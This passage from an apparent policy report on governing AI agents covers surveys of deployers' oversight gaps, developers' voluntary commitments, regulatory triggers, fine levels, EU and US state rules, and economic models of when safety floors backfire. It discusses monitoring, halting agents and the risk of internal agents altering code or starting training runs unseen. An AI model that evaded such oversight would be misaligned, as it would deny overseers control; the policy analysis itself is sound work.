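| EY, technology companies | 500 US leaders, at director level or above, in companies with at least 5,000 employees | 52% of departments' AI projects lack formal approval or oversight; 85% of leaders put speed to market first |
| EY, large US companies | 202 senior AI decision-makers at public companies with revenue of at least $1bn | 91% use agents, and 49% of those have not tailored their governance to agents |
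| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions; 6% have full control coverage |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500m | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |

Some of these results are less alarming once the wording is clear. The 6% figure covers organisations that have all three of monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Individual controls are far more common. Among respondents, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all agents.

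The 85% chose speed and "iterative innovation", with risks managed along the way, over "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". Many careful companies would make the same choice. EY also defines autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which would be far more capable than a refund agent.

Of Vanson Bourne's respondents, 87% wanted a "better way" to control AI. This could mean a quicker way, as the same proportion said that AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive.

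The gap between policy and practice is more worrying. In an EY survey, 98% of organisations had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (consultant Mark Neely, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, 2026). In the same survey, 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, 2026).

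The Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites supports this. In addition to the excessive privileges and inconsistent access controls mentioned earlier, it found that 79% of organisations reported that agents were creating access routes that are hard to monitor. The Alliance's members include companies that sell security products. Deloitte, which sells consulting, estimates that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature governance for agents.

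A missing control is a sign of underinvestment only if it would prevent more harm than it costs, and none of these surveys makes that comparison. In the earlier verification example, a deployer that paid for all the harm would still leave half its agents' work unchecked, because checking more would cost more than the harm it prevented. Many agents also do work in which errors matter little. In the Oxford Economics survey, 83% of respondents used agents for lower-risk internal tasks. Controls can also disrupt projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that, in a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project.

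The gaps may also be temporary. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 47% of respondents reported heavy AI investment in security, privacy, governance and compliance, more than in any other area. Strong governance was among the highest priorities for 45%, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. The figures would look much the same whether companies are still learning what to build or have decided to leave the risk with others.

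Some deployers may be missing controls that would pay for themselves. Among organisations with EY's full coverage, 64% named time or cost savings as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of the rest. If the controls produced those savings, other deployers would need better information more than heavier penalties. But well-run organisations may be better at both implementing controls and achieving savings, and EconoTimes notes that the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

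Incident figures also leave it unclear how far voluntary investment goes. In the Oxford Economics survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention, but EY did not ask how severe it was. Choi cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls. Unless organisations without incidents were much more likely to have these controls, that is not strong evidence that the controls prevent incidents. A better test of the externality argument would compare the controls a company uses to protect its own money with those it uses to protect outsiders.

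### Developers' promises and calls for binding rules

Developers have made more prominent public promises than deployers. In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing would also have scored zero, and there can be good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the scores measure public evidence of compliance better than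 they measure compliance itself.

Some developers have since given outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It kept the right to redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

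Government pressure has also made it harder to tell what is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government early access to leading models. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

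Many people in the industry now want governments to do more. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company that would slow down only if its competitors did has good reason to want such a law. But an established company may also welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". These proposals concern how developers train and release models, so they would not require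 a retailer to limit its refund agent.

Competition law makes it risky for companies to solve the problem by private agreement. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

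A safety motive does not necessarily make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the problem.

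The lawsuit concerns developers, but deployers face the same law. Two competing retailers that agreed to delay their refund agents until both had controls would take a legal risk. They could more safely share information about attacks or help write an open technical standard for stop buttons, but doing so would not oblige either of them to build anything. A law requiring both to have controls would remove the need for an agreement.

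## How would a regulatory threshold change what deployers build?

A law that binds every competing deployer has to set a trigger, which determines the firms or systems it covers, and a safety floor, which determines the controls they must have. Even a strict floor does nothing about the retailer's refund agent if the trigger excludes it, and covering every agent achieves little if the floor requires only a notice on a website.

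### Choosing which deployments to cover

A good trigger covers the deployments that could do the most harm, and firms can avoid it only through changes that make those deployments safer. Common triggers differ widely in how well they meet these two criteria.

| Trigger | Link to possible harm | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the model | Weak, because one model can draft emails or pay suppliers | Rent a model just under the limit |
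| Capability in tests | Moderate, because tests ignore what the deployer lets the agent touch | Add tools after the test |
| Autonomy | Strong for errors that nobody checks | Put a human in the loop, in substance or in name |
| Sector or use | Strong for listed uses, absent for the rest | Describe the use differently |
| Scale of deployment | Strong for frequent small harms, weak for rare large ones | Split the business or stay small |

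Computing power appeals to lawmakers as a threshold because developers can measure it before they release a model. But it reflects how the model was built, and the retailer that rents the model decides which accounts it can reach. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide to AI legislation, treat this as a general trade-off in which rules become blunter the further up the supply chain they apply.

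A threshold based on capability has a similar weakness, because the damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic put its flagship model in charge of a small office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000. The losses were small because the agent ran only a vending machine. With access to a retailer's payment system, the same model could have lost far more.

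A threshold based on autonomy comes closer to the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses how to pursue the user's goal, so its actions can be hard to predict. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions use a trigger of this kind. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person can interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by employing a competent reviewer, which is itself a control. The risk is that the reviewer approves everything, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

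The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets its threshold by type of decision. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services if an automated system materially influences them. It excludes routine processes such as customer service triage. The refund agent is probably outside the law, although a hijacker could use it to leak thousands of customers' bank details. The list of covered decisions is better suited to addressing unfair decisions than harm from a badly contained agent.

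California's rules also have size limits, covering businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28m, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits. The number of people an agent could affect is a better measure of danger than revenue, because a ten-person company can run an agent that serves a million people, and some firms deliberately stay just below a size limit.

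A trigger designed for control infrastructure could combine that number with what the agent may do without approval and how hard its actions are to undo. The rule would then cover an agent that can move customers' money but not one that only drafts replies. A deployer could avoid the trigger by narrowing the agent's permissions, which would also reduce the harm the agent could do. But a regulator would have to inspect those permissions, whereas it can look up revenue in a company's accounts.

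### How large must the fine be?

The deployer in the $2 million example will build controls only if the expected penalty for going without them covers its $1.2m shortfall:

yearly chance of detection × fine ≥ $1.2m

With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must reach $12m. If the chance falls to 5%, a $12m fine has an expected cost of only $0.6m, so the deployer again saves money by building nothing unless the fine rises to $24m. If the chance rises to 20%, a $6m fine is enough.

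A regulator could have a 10% chance each year of detecting an uncontrolled deployer without inspections, just by investigating every accident that causes the $50m harm. The deployer has a 10% yearly chance of causing such an accident, and the investigation would expose its missing controls. But Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event is an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. The deployer would also owe the fine while paying its $10m share of the damage, when it might have little money left.

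Other sanctions reduce the fine needed. Suppose a regulator that found the missing controls also suspended the agent, costing the deployer $5m in lost profit. A $7m fine would then have the same effect as a $12m fine alone.

Legal limits can keep fines below the necessary level. Most breaches by deployers under the EU's AI Act carry fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide. For a large company, the limit is the higher figure. If the example were in euros, a €15m fine would be enough at a 10% detection rate. At 5%, only a company with turnover of at least €800m could face the necessary €24m fine. A 2026 amendment makes the lower figure the limit for small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. A small mid-cap with turnover of €100m would risk no more than €3m, so the detection rate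 would have to reach 40%. These are maximum fines, and a typical fine may be much smaller.

Colorado's penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Reaching $12m would take 600 violations, which is possible if each affected consumer counts as a separate violation. But Colorado's requirements should cost much less than $2m to meet, so a smaller fine would be enough.

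A more serious weakness is that deployers get to fix a breach before the state acts. Colorado's attorney general, who alone enforces the law, must first give 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). A deployer that can safely wait for that notice has almost no expected fine for a first breach. If the chance of detection is 10% a year, it would wait ten years on average before having to build anything. A right to fix honest mistakes is reasonable, but it has to exclude firms that chose not to comply.

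The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Crenshaw wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, a grace period, or staged dates. Either a delay or a promise of leniency lowers a deployer's expected fine.

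### Floors that are too low or too high

The earlier verification example shows how the level of the threshold matters. In that example, unchecked agents would cause $5m of harm a year, and a deployer that bears 20% of the harm checks only 10% of the agents' work. Suppose the agents also earn the deployer $4.8m a year before the costs of checking and harm, and nobody else benefits from them.

| Required share of work checked | What a compliant deployer does | Deployer's profit | Net benefit to everyone | Fine needed at 10% detection |
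|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Checks 10% | $3.85m | $0.25m | None |
| 8% | Checks 10% | $3.85m | $0.25m | None |
| 50% | Checks 50% | $3.05m | $1.05m | $8m |
| 80% | Checks 80% | $1.40m | $0.60m | $24.5m |
| 100% | Stops using agents | $0 | $0 | $38.5m |

The 8% floor changes nothing because the deployer already does more. Real floors can have the same problem. If the answers to the EY and Oxford Economics survey are accurate, a law requiring only the ability to halt an agent or revoke its access immediately would affect about a third of organisations. It might still stop the others from gaining an advantage by going without that ability.

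With a 50% floor, the extra checking prevents more harm than it costs. At 80%, it prevents less than it costs, although the result is still better than having no floor. At 100%, checking would cost $5m, more than the agents earn, so a law-abiding deployer stops using them. In this example, that ends a deployment that was worth having even without regulation. If the agents had earned only $3m, their total cost would have exceeded their value at every level of checking, and stopping would have been right.

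A higher floor also requires a larger fine. With a $12m fine and a 10% chance of detection, the deployer expects to lose $1.2m by breaking the rule. It will meet the 50% floor, which costs it $0.8m, but ignore the 80% floor, which costs it $2.45m. A regulator that raises the floor without strengthening enforcement may therefore end up with fewer controls. Some floors can make compliant firms less safe, for example by drawing money away from controls the rule does not mention.

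### What the law requires of deployers in December 2026

The most detailed floor is in the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires a deployer to

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
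- report serious incidents immediately; and
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them.

These duties match several parts of control infrastructure, but the article does not mention rollback or containment. The provider's instructions may require permission limits, in which case the provider sets much of the minimum the deployer must meet. If a vendor keeps the logs, this article does not require the deployer to obtain them.

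None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In the meantime, deployers must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the same regulation softened this duty.

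Even after those dates, many agents will remain outside the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but the refund agent probably would not. High-risk systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private deployer therefore has a reason to install a system early and avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it safer. How long such a system stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

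In the United States, the main new state rules for deployers begin on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Oversight, monitoring, suspension, incident reports, logs |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Notices, explanations, records for three years, human review on request |
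| California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Notices, access to information, an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Connecticut's AI law | 1 October 2026 | Among others, saying in layoff notices whether AI was involved |

Colorado's original AI law would have required reasonable care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them. The deployer then has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. If the person asks, the deployer must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, access to the main evidence and authority to overrule the system, and must not simply default to its output. The law therefore specifies human review fairly exactly, but this control corrects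 mistakes in individual cases and does little to stop a malfunctioning agent.

The date is also uncertain because the AI developer xAI sued over the original law. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the case could delay the replacement, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended.

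Connecticut's rule on layoff notices is already in force but does not require any limit on what an agent can do. Curl and Rozenshtein also list an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and California rules against discrimination by automated employment systems. These laws and rules give employers a reason to test their systems, but they do not set a general minimum standard for controls.

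Older, technology-neutral rules also apply to some deployers. In Britain, financial regulation holds managers responsible for their firm's conduct even when software carries it out. Reed and colleagues doubt this is enough for AI agents, because it assumes managers can foresee and control what the technology does. The companies that supplied the technology have much of the relevant knowledge.

More American rules may follow. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though a federal standard is possible.

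### Thresholds that bind developers, and the internal-use gap

The best-known American AI safety laws place no duties on ordinary deployers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500m. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also regulates developers of the most advanced models. A retailer that rents such a model does not become a frontier developer, however much access it gives its agent. The laws may still help the retailer if they lead developers to supply safer models.

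Developers are also deployers when they use their own systems to write code, run experiments or analyse users' data. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this use can be riskier than a public release. Employees may work with versions that comply with any request, and an internal agent may be able to alter code or start training another model. Because customers, journalists and outside researchers never see these systems, regulators don't get the usual warnings of trouble.

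A rule tied to market release can completely miss AI systems used inside a company. Kwon and Casper give the example of the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally, whatever the system can do inside the company.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address the risks of internal use through quarterly summaries. But Kwon and Casper find that neither law defines "extensively", a key word in the trigger, or specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither state requires independent verification of developers' reports. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a voluntary step toward this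 kind of oversight.

The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger because it also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Its research exemption applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research. However, developers themselves decide which changes to their most powerful models are material enough to require a new assessment.

Colorado's law avoids part of the problem by regulating decisions. A bank that builds a loan-scoring system only for its own use is not a developer under the law, but it is still a deployer if the system influences who gets a loan. A similar trigger for agents would apply as soon as an agent could take a consequential action, whether or not anyone had put it on the market.

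### Setting and revising the floor

Control techniques can change faster than legislation. In the verification example, the best floor is 50% at today's cost of checking. If that cost halved, the best floor would rise to 100% and everyone's combined costs would fall to $2.5m a year, compared with about $3.1m if the floor stayed at 50%. Halving the cost of checking is realistic, since Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers by much more than half.

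Detailed technical standards have so far been too slow to arrive. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

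A regulator can specify a result and let firms choose the technique. For example, it could require a deployer to stop an agent and all its helpers within one minute, and to show this in a timed drill. A published standard could then offer one accepted way to comply. The AI Act uses standards this way. A system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but the provider may use another method. The standard can therefore be updated without changing the requirement.

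The law can also refer to current practice. The EU's 2026 amendments include a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under the accompanying explanation, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the problem. A standard like this automatically becomes stricter as techniques improve. The drawback is uncertainty, because a deployer may not learn until an investigation that its controls have fallen behind. Annual guidance with examples of acceptable controls would reduce this uncertainty, especially for small firms.

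Some revisions need legal force but not new legislation. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. A regulator with similar power over the floor could review it each year against incident reports and the cost of controls. The review would need cost data, but Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Without one, the state cannot tell whether a floor resembles the 50% or the 100% in the example.

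Individual deployments also need to be retested when they change. Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of updates likely to materially affect a system's performance, and a regulatory floor could require the deployer to repeat its safety tests after each notice. These notices would not cover what Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions, even if nobody has updated it. A deployer would therefore also need to test its agents at regular intervals, and more often where they can do serious harm.

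## Can a safety floor reduce safety?

A rule for deployers can also change what developers do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Laufer imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. Suppliers could relax their checks because restaurants would inspect the ingredients anyway. If suppliers cut back by more than restaurants added, the food would become less safe.

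*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) proves that a safety floor on deployers alone can reduce safety in a model of the AI supply chain.

### A floor that lets the developer stop

In the simplest version of the model, a developer builds an amount of safety, g, into its AI model. A deployer then adds a further amount, d, and sells a product with total safety g + d. Suppose customers pay $2m for each unit of safety, and the two firms split that revenue equally. Safety gets steadily harder to add, so g units cost the developer $g² million and d units cost the deployer $d² million. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are

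developer: (g + d) − g²

deployer: (g + d) − d²

Without any rules, one more unit of safety earns each firm $1m. It costs the developer 2g and the deployer 2d, so each provides 0.5 units. Total safety is 1.0, and each firm makes $0.75m.

Suppose a law requires the deployer's final product to reach 0.9, a level it already exceeds. The deployer will still add 0.5 if the developer adds at least 0.4, and otherwise it will add just enough to reach 0.9. Below 0.4, the developer receives $0.9m however little it adds, so it does best by adding nothing and keeping the whole $0.9m. If it adds 0.4 or more, its best choice is still 0.5, which earns only $0.75m. The developer therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

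This works only if the deployer stays in business. Adding all 0.9 units costs it $0.81m and brings in $0.9m, leaving a profit of $0.09m. That is much less than the $0.75m it made before, but better than giving up the product.

By the same reasoning, floors between 0.75 and 1 unit reduce safety. If the developer adds nothing beyond the floor, it earns one million for each unit the floor requires, so it stops investing once the floor exceeds 0.75. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor just above 0.75 reduces safety the most, by about a quarter.

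If the floor is above 1.0, the deployer would lose money if it did all the work, so the developer has to contribute just enough to keep the deployer in the market. With a floor of 1.15, the developer adds only 0.08. Safety rises to 1.15, but the deployer makes no profit, and the firms together spend $1.16m on safety. If they shared the work more evenly, the same level would cost $0.66m.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
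|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| Final product at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | $0.90m | $0.09m |
| Final product at least 1.15 | 0.08 | 1.07 | 1.15 | $1.14m | $0 |
| Developer at least 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | $0.74m | $0.85m |
| Developer at least 0.6, final product at least 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 | $0.79m | $0.85m |

A safety floor can backfire only if it is at or below the level of safety the firms would reach anyway. A regulator could avoid this by setting a higher floor, but it would have to know that level, which varies between markets. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, a single floor for three markets lowers safety in two of them and lowers total safety across the three.

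Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level backfires whenever each firm gets a share of the revenue, even if the split is unequal. The harmful range widens as the developer's share grows. With the costs above, it runs from 0.9 to 1.0 if the developer gets 20% of revenue, and from about 0.61 to 1.0 if it gets 80%. A floor can also backfire in a version of the model where firms invest in performance as well as safety.

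A deployer whose profit had fallen from $0.75m to $0.09m would want to renegotiate. Suppose the firms can agree on a new split after the government announces the floor, and they choose the one that maximises the product of their profits, a standard way to model bargaining. With a floor of 0.9, they would cut the developer's share to just under 20%. At that share the developer prefers to keep investing, and safety stays at 1.0. With renegotiation, only floors between about 0.93 and 1.0 would still backfire.

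### Floors for both firms

In the last row of the table, the law requires the developer to add at least 0.6 and the final product to reach 1.15. The developer has no reason to exceed 0.6, because extra safety up to 0.65 would only save the deployer money, and each unit beyond that would cost the developer more than the $1m it earns. The deployer adds the remaining 0.55. Both firms make more than they did without rules, and the product is safer.

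A restriction can make both firms richer because each unit of safety one firm adds also earns the other $1m, and neither firm counts the other's gain when it decides how much to add. This is the same free riding as in the earlier example of two firms with a shared filter. In this example, the firms' combined profit is highest when each adds 1.0, which doubles safety to 2.0 and gives each a profit of $1m.

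The developer and deployer could not reach this outcome through a promise alone, because the deployer moves last. Suppose they agree on 0.6 and 0.55 without a law. After the developer adds 0.6, the deployer can gain $2,500 by adding 0.5 instead of 0.55. This costs the developer $50,000 and leaves it with $0.74m, less than it would make without an agreement. A developer that foresees this will not add 0.6. The law makes the deployer's promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

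Setting both floors prevents backfiring only if they are high enough. If the final product has to reach only 0.9, a developer floor below about 0.39 is too low, because the developer does better by cutting its contribution down to the floor. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this model. Set at 0.6, it raises safety to 1.1, although the developer loses slightly.

An obvious objection is that the firms would not need a law, because if a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce these floors, a court could enforce the same numbers in a contract. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues accept that their result can be read as showing that a fixed revenue share is a poor contract. A law would still help where a developer has too many customers to check each one's work, or where a small deployer has no power to negotiate terms. It would also protect outsiders,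 whom the model leaves out because its firms respond only to what customers will pay.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy studies the same kind of floor in the model with competing travel agencies and finds that it never lowers investment in safety. In that model, competition already pushes agencies to invest. The biggest difference from the previous model is how the developer gets paid.

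Tsoy's developer trains its model first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. If the agency pays a flat subscription, the developer receives, on top of the cost of running the model,

fee = φ × (agency's gain from using AI − its accident costs − its own safety spending)

where φ is the developer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. An agency with a large compliance bill therefore pays a lower fee. If the developer leaves more of the safety work to its customers, it has to bear part of their extra cost.

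Suppose the firms in the earlier example use this payment rule. The developer invests first, and the firms then agree on a flat fee equal to half of what remains after the deployer's safety costs. The deployer now keeps the full $2m from each extra unit of safety it adds, so it adds 1.0. The developer still adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5 and a profit of $0.75m.

A floor of 1.4 is slightly below that total, so it is the kind that backfired before. If the developer now contributed nothing, the deployer would have to spend $1.96m to earn $2.8m, leaving $0.84m to share, of which the developer would get $0.42m. The developer therefore keeps adding 0.5. With a stricter floor of 1.8, it raises its contribution to 0.6, because each unit it adds makes compliance cheaper for the deployer and increases the fee. In this example, changing only the payment rule is enough to stop the floor from backfiring.

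The models also differ in how a deployer responds when the developer does less. In the first model, an unregulated deployer adds 0.5 whatever it receives, so a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The weak floor removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's agencies fill the gap even without a floor. If an agency wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety training, it adds 60 when the developer supplies 40 and 70 when the developer supplies 30. A floor of 90 changes nothing because it gives the developer no new opportunity to save money.

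A floor of 150 would make each agency add 110. If the developer were already supplying 120 and the agencies nothing, the developer would still supply at least 120 and might supply the full 150. Safety rises in both cases. But if the floor is too strict, agencies may stop using AI, or the developer may leave the market.

The models also give different results for rules on developers. In the first, requiring the developer to add 0.6 raises final safety by 0.1. In Tsoy's, requiring the developer to supply 70 units of training instead of 40 leads each agency to cut its own contribution from 60 to 30, so the total stays at 100. Such a rule can still avoid duplicated work, but it makes the product safer only if the developer has to supply more than 100 units. Similarly, while the agencies are still adding their own training, a subsidy raises total safety only if it goes to them.

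Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay in proportion to safety. Neither model measures a real market, and Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that their model does not evaluate any existing law.

### Which model fits real contracts?

Whether a safety floor reduces safety may depend on the deployer. A small retailer that pays a developer's list price for each use of a model cannot get a discount when a new law makes its checks more expensive. The developer's income depends on how much the retailer uses the model, regardless of who pays for safety. This is closer to the fixed revenue share, so backfiring is more plausible. A large bank that negotiates its own contract could insist on a lower price, or on controls that reduce its compliance costs, which is closer to Tsoy's model.

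Researchers could use contracts and prices to test which description is right. One test is whether, after a new rule raises deployers' costs, the affected customers get lower fees or more help than similar customers elsewhere. If fees don't change and developers do less, that supports the backfiring model. Another test is how deployers respond when a new version of an AI model resists hidden instructions better. Tsoy's agencies would cut their own training by about as much as the AI model had improved, while deployers in the other model would carry on as before.

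Few laws offer a clear test of whether regulating deployers leads developers to weaken their safeguards. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and deployers, and Colorado's law mostly concerns notices and appeals, whose cost depends little on the developer's model. When a single state regulates deployers, a developer that sells one model worldwide has little reason to weaken it, since its other customers would notice. A floor is more likely to backfire for safeguards that a developer builds for one regulated industry, such as tests of a medical model, because nearly every buyer would fall under the same rule.

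In an extension to the model, Tsoy finds that competition between developers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as switching developers costs something. Competition might be expected to increase that investment, because a retailer that can easily switch can leave a developer that pushes too much work onto its customers. Switching costs matter much more in another 2026 model.

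### Meeting the visible requirement

Even a floor that doesn't backfire may achieve little if it covers only what an inspector or customer can easily see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a developer that chooses how open its system will be to inspection, for example through documentation and test access, and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of openness. In the paper, proxy compliance means meeting that standard while reducing harm by less than would be best for society.

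The developer has two reasons to stop exactly at the visible minimum. More openness costs money, and it makes it easier to prove that the system caused harm, which exposes the developer to penalties. Once the developer has won the customer, it gains nothing from being more open.

The deployer could make up for this by monitoring the system closely. In the model, the deployer monitors because the evidence helps it recover some of its losses from the developer. But a deployer that has built its prompts, tools and staff training around one AI system cannot credibly threaten to leave, so its complaints are less effective and it monitors less. With less evidence, the developer expects fewer penalties and does less to reduce harm.

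The paper's worked example puts numbers on this chain. Without any effort by the developer, the chance of harm is 0.6. Let x be the amount by which the developer reduces it, m the deployer's monitoring, s the cost of switching and A the strength of independent audits. The visible minimum is 0.2. The choices then satisfy

m = (0.6 − x) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

x = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + A, up to a maximum of 0.6

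In the first equation, the deployer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost as much as the extra compensation it could expect. Higher switching costs reduce that compensation. In the second equation, the developer reduces harm until a further reduction would cost as much as the penalties it avoids. With no monitoring or audits, evidence of a harm emerges about 18% of the time. The division by 1 + m appears because the developer knows that a safer system will attract less monitoring.

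| Setting | Monitoring (m) | Reduction in harm (x) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch (s = 9), no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch (s = 1), no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, with independent audits (A = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Easier switching cuts expected harm by about 27%. Adding audits eliminates the rest, and the deployer then stops monitoring because it has nothing left to find.

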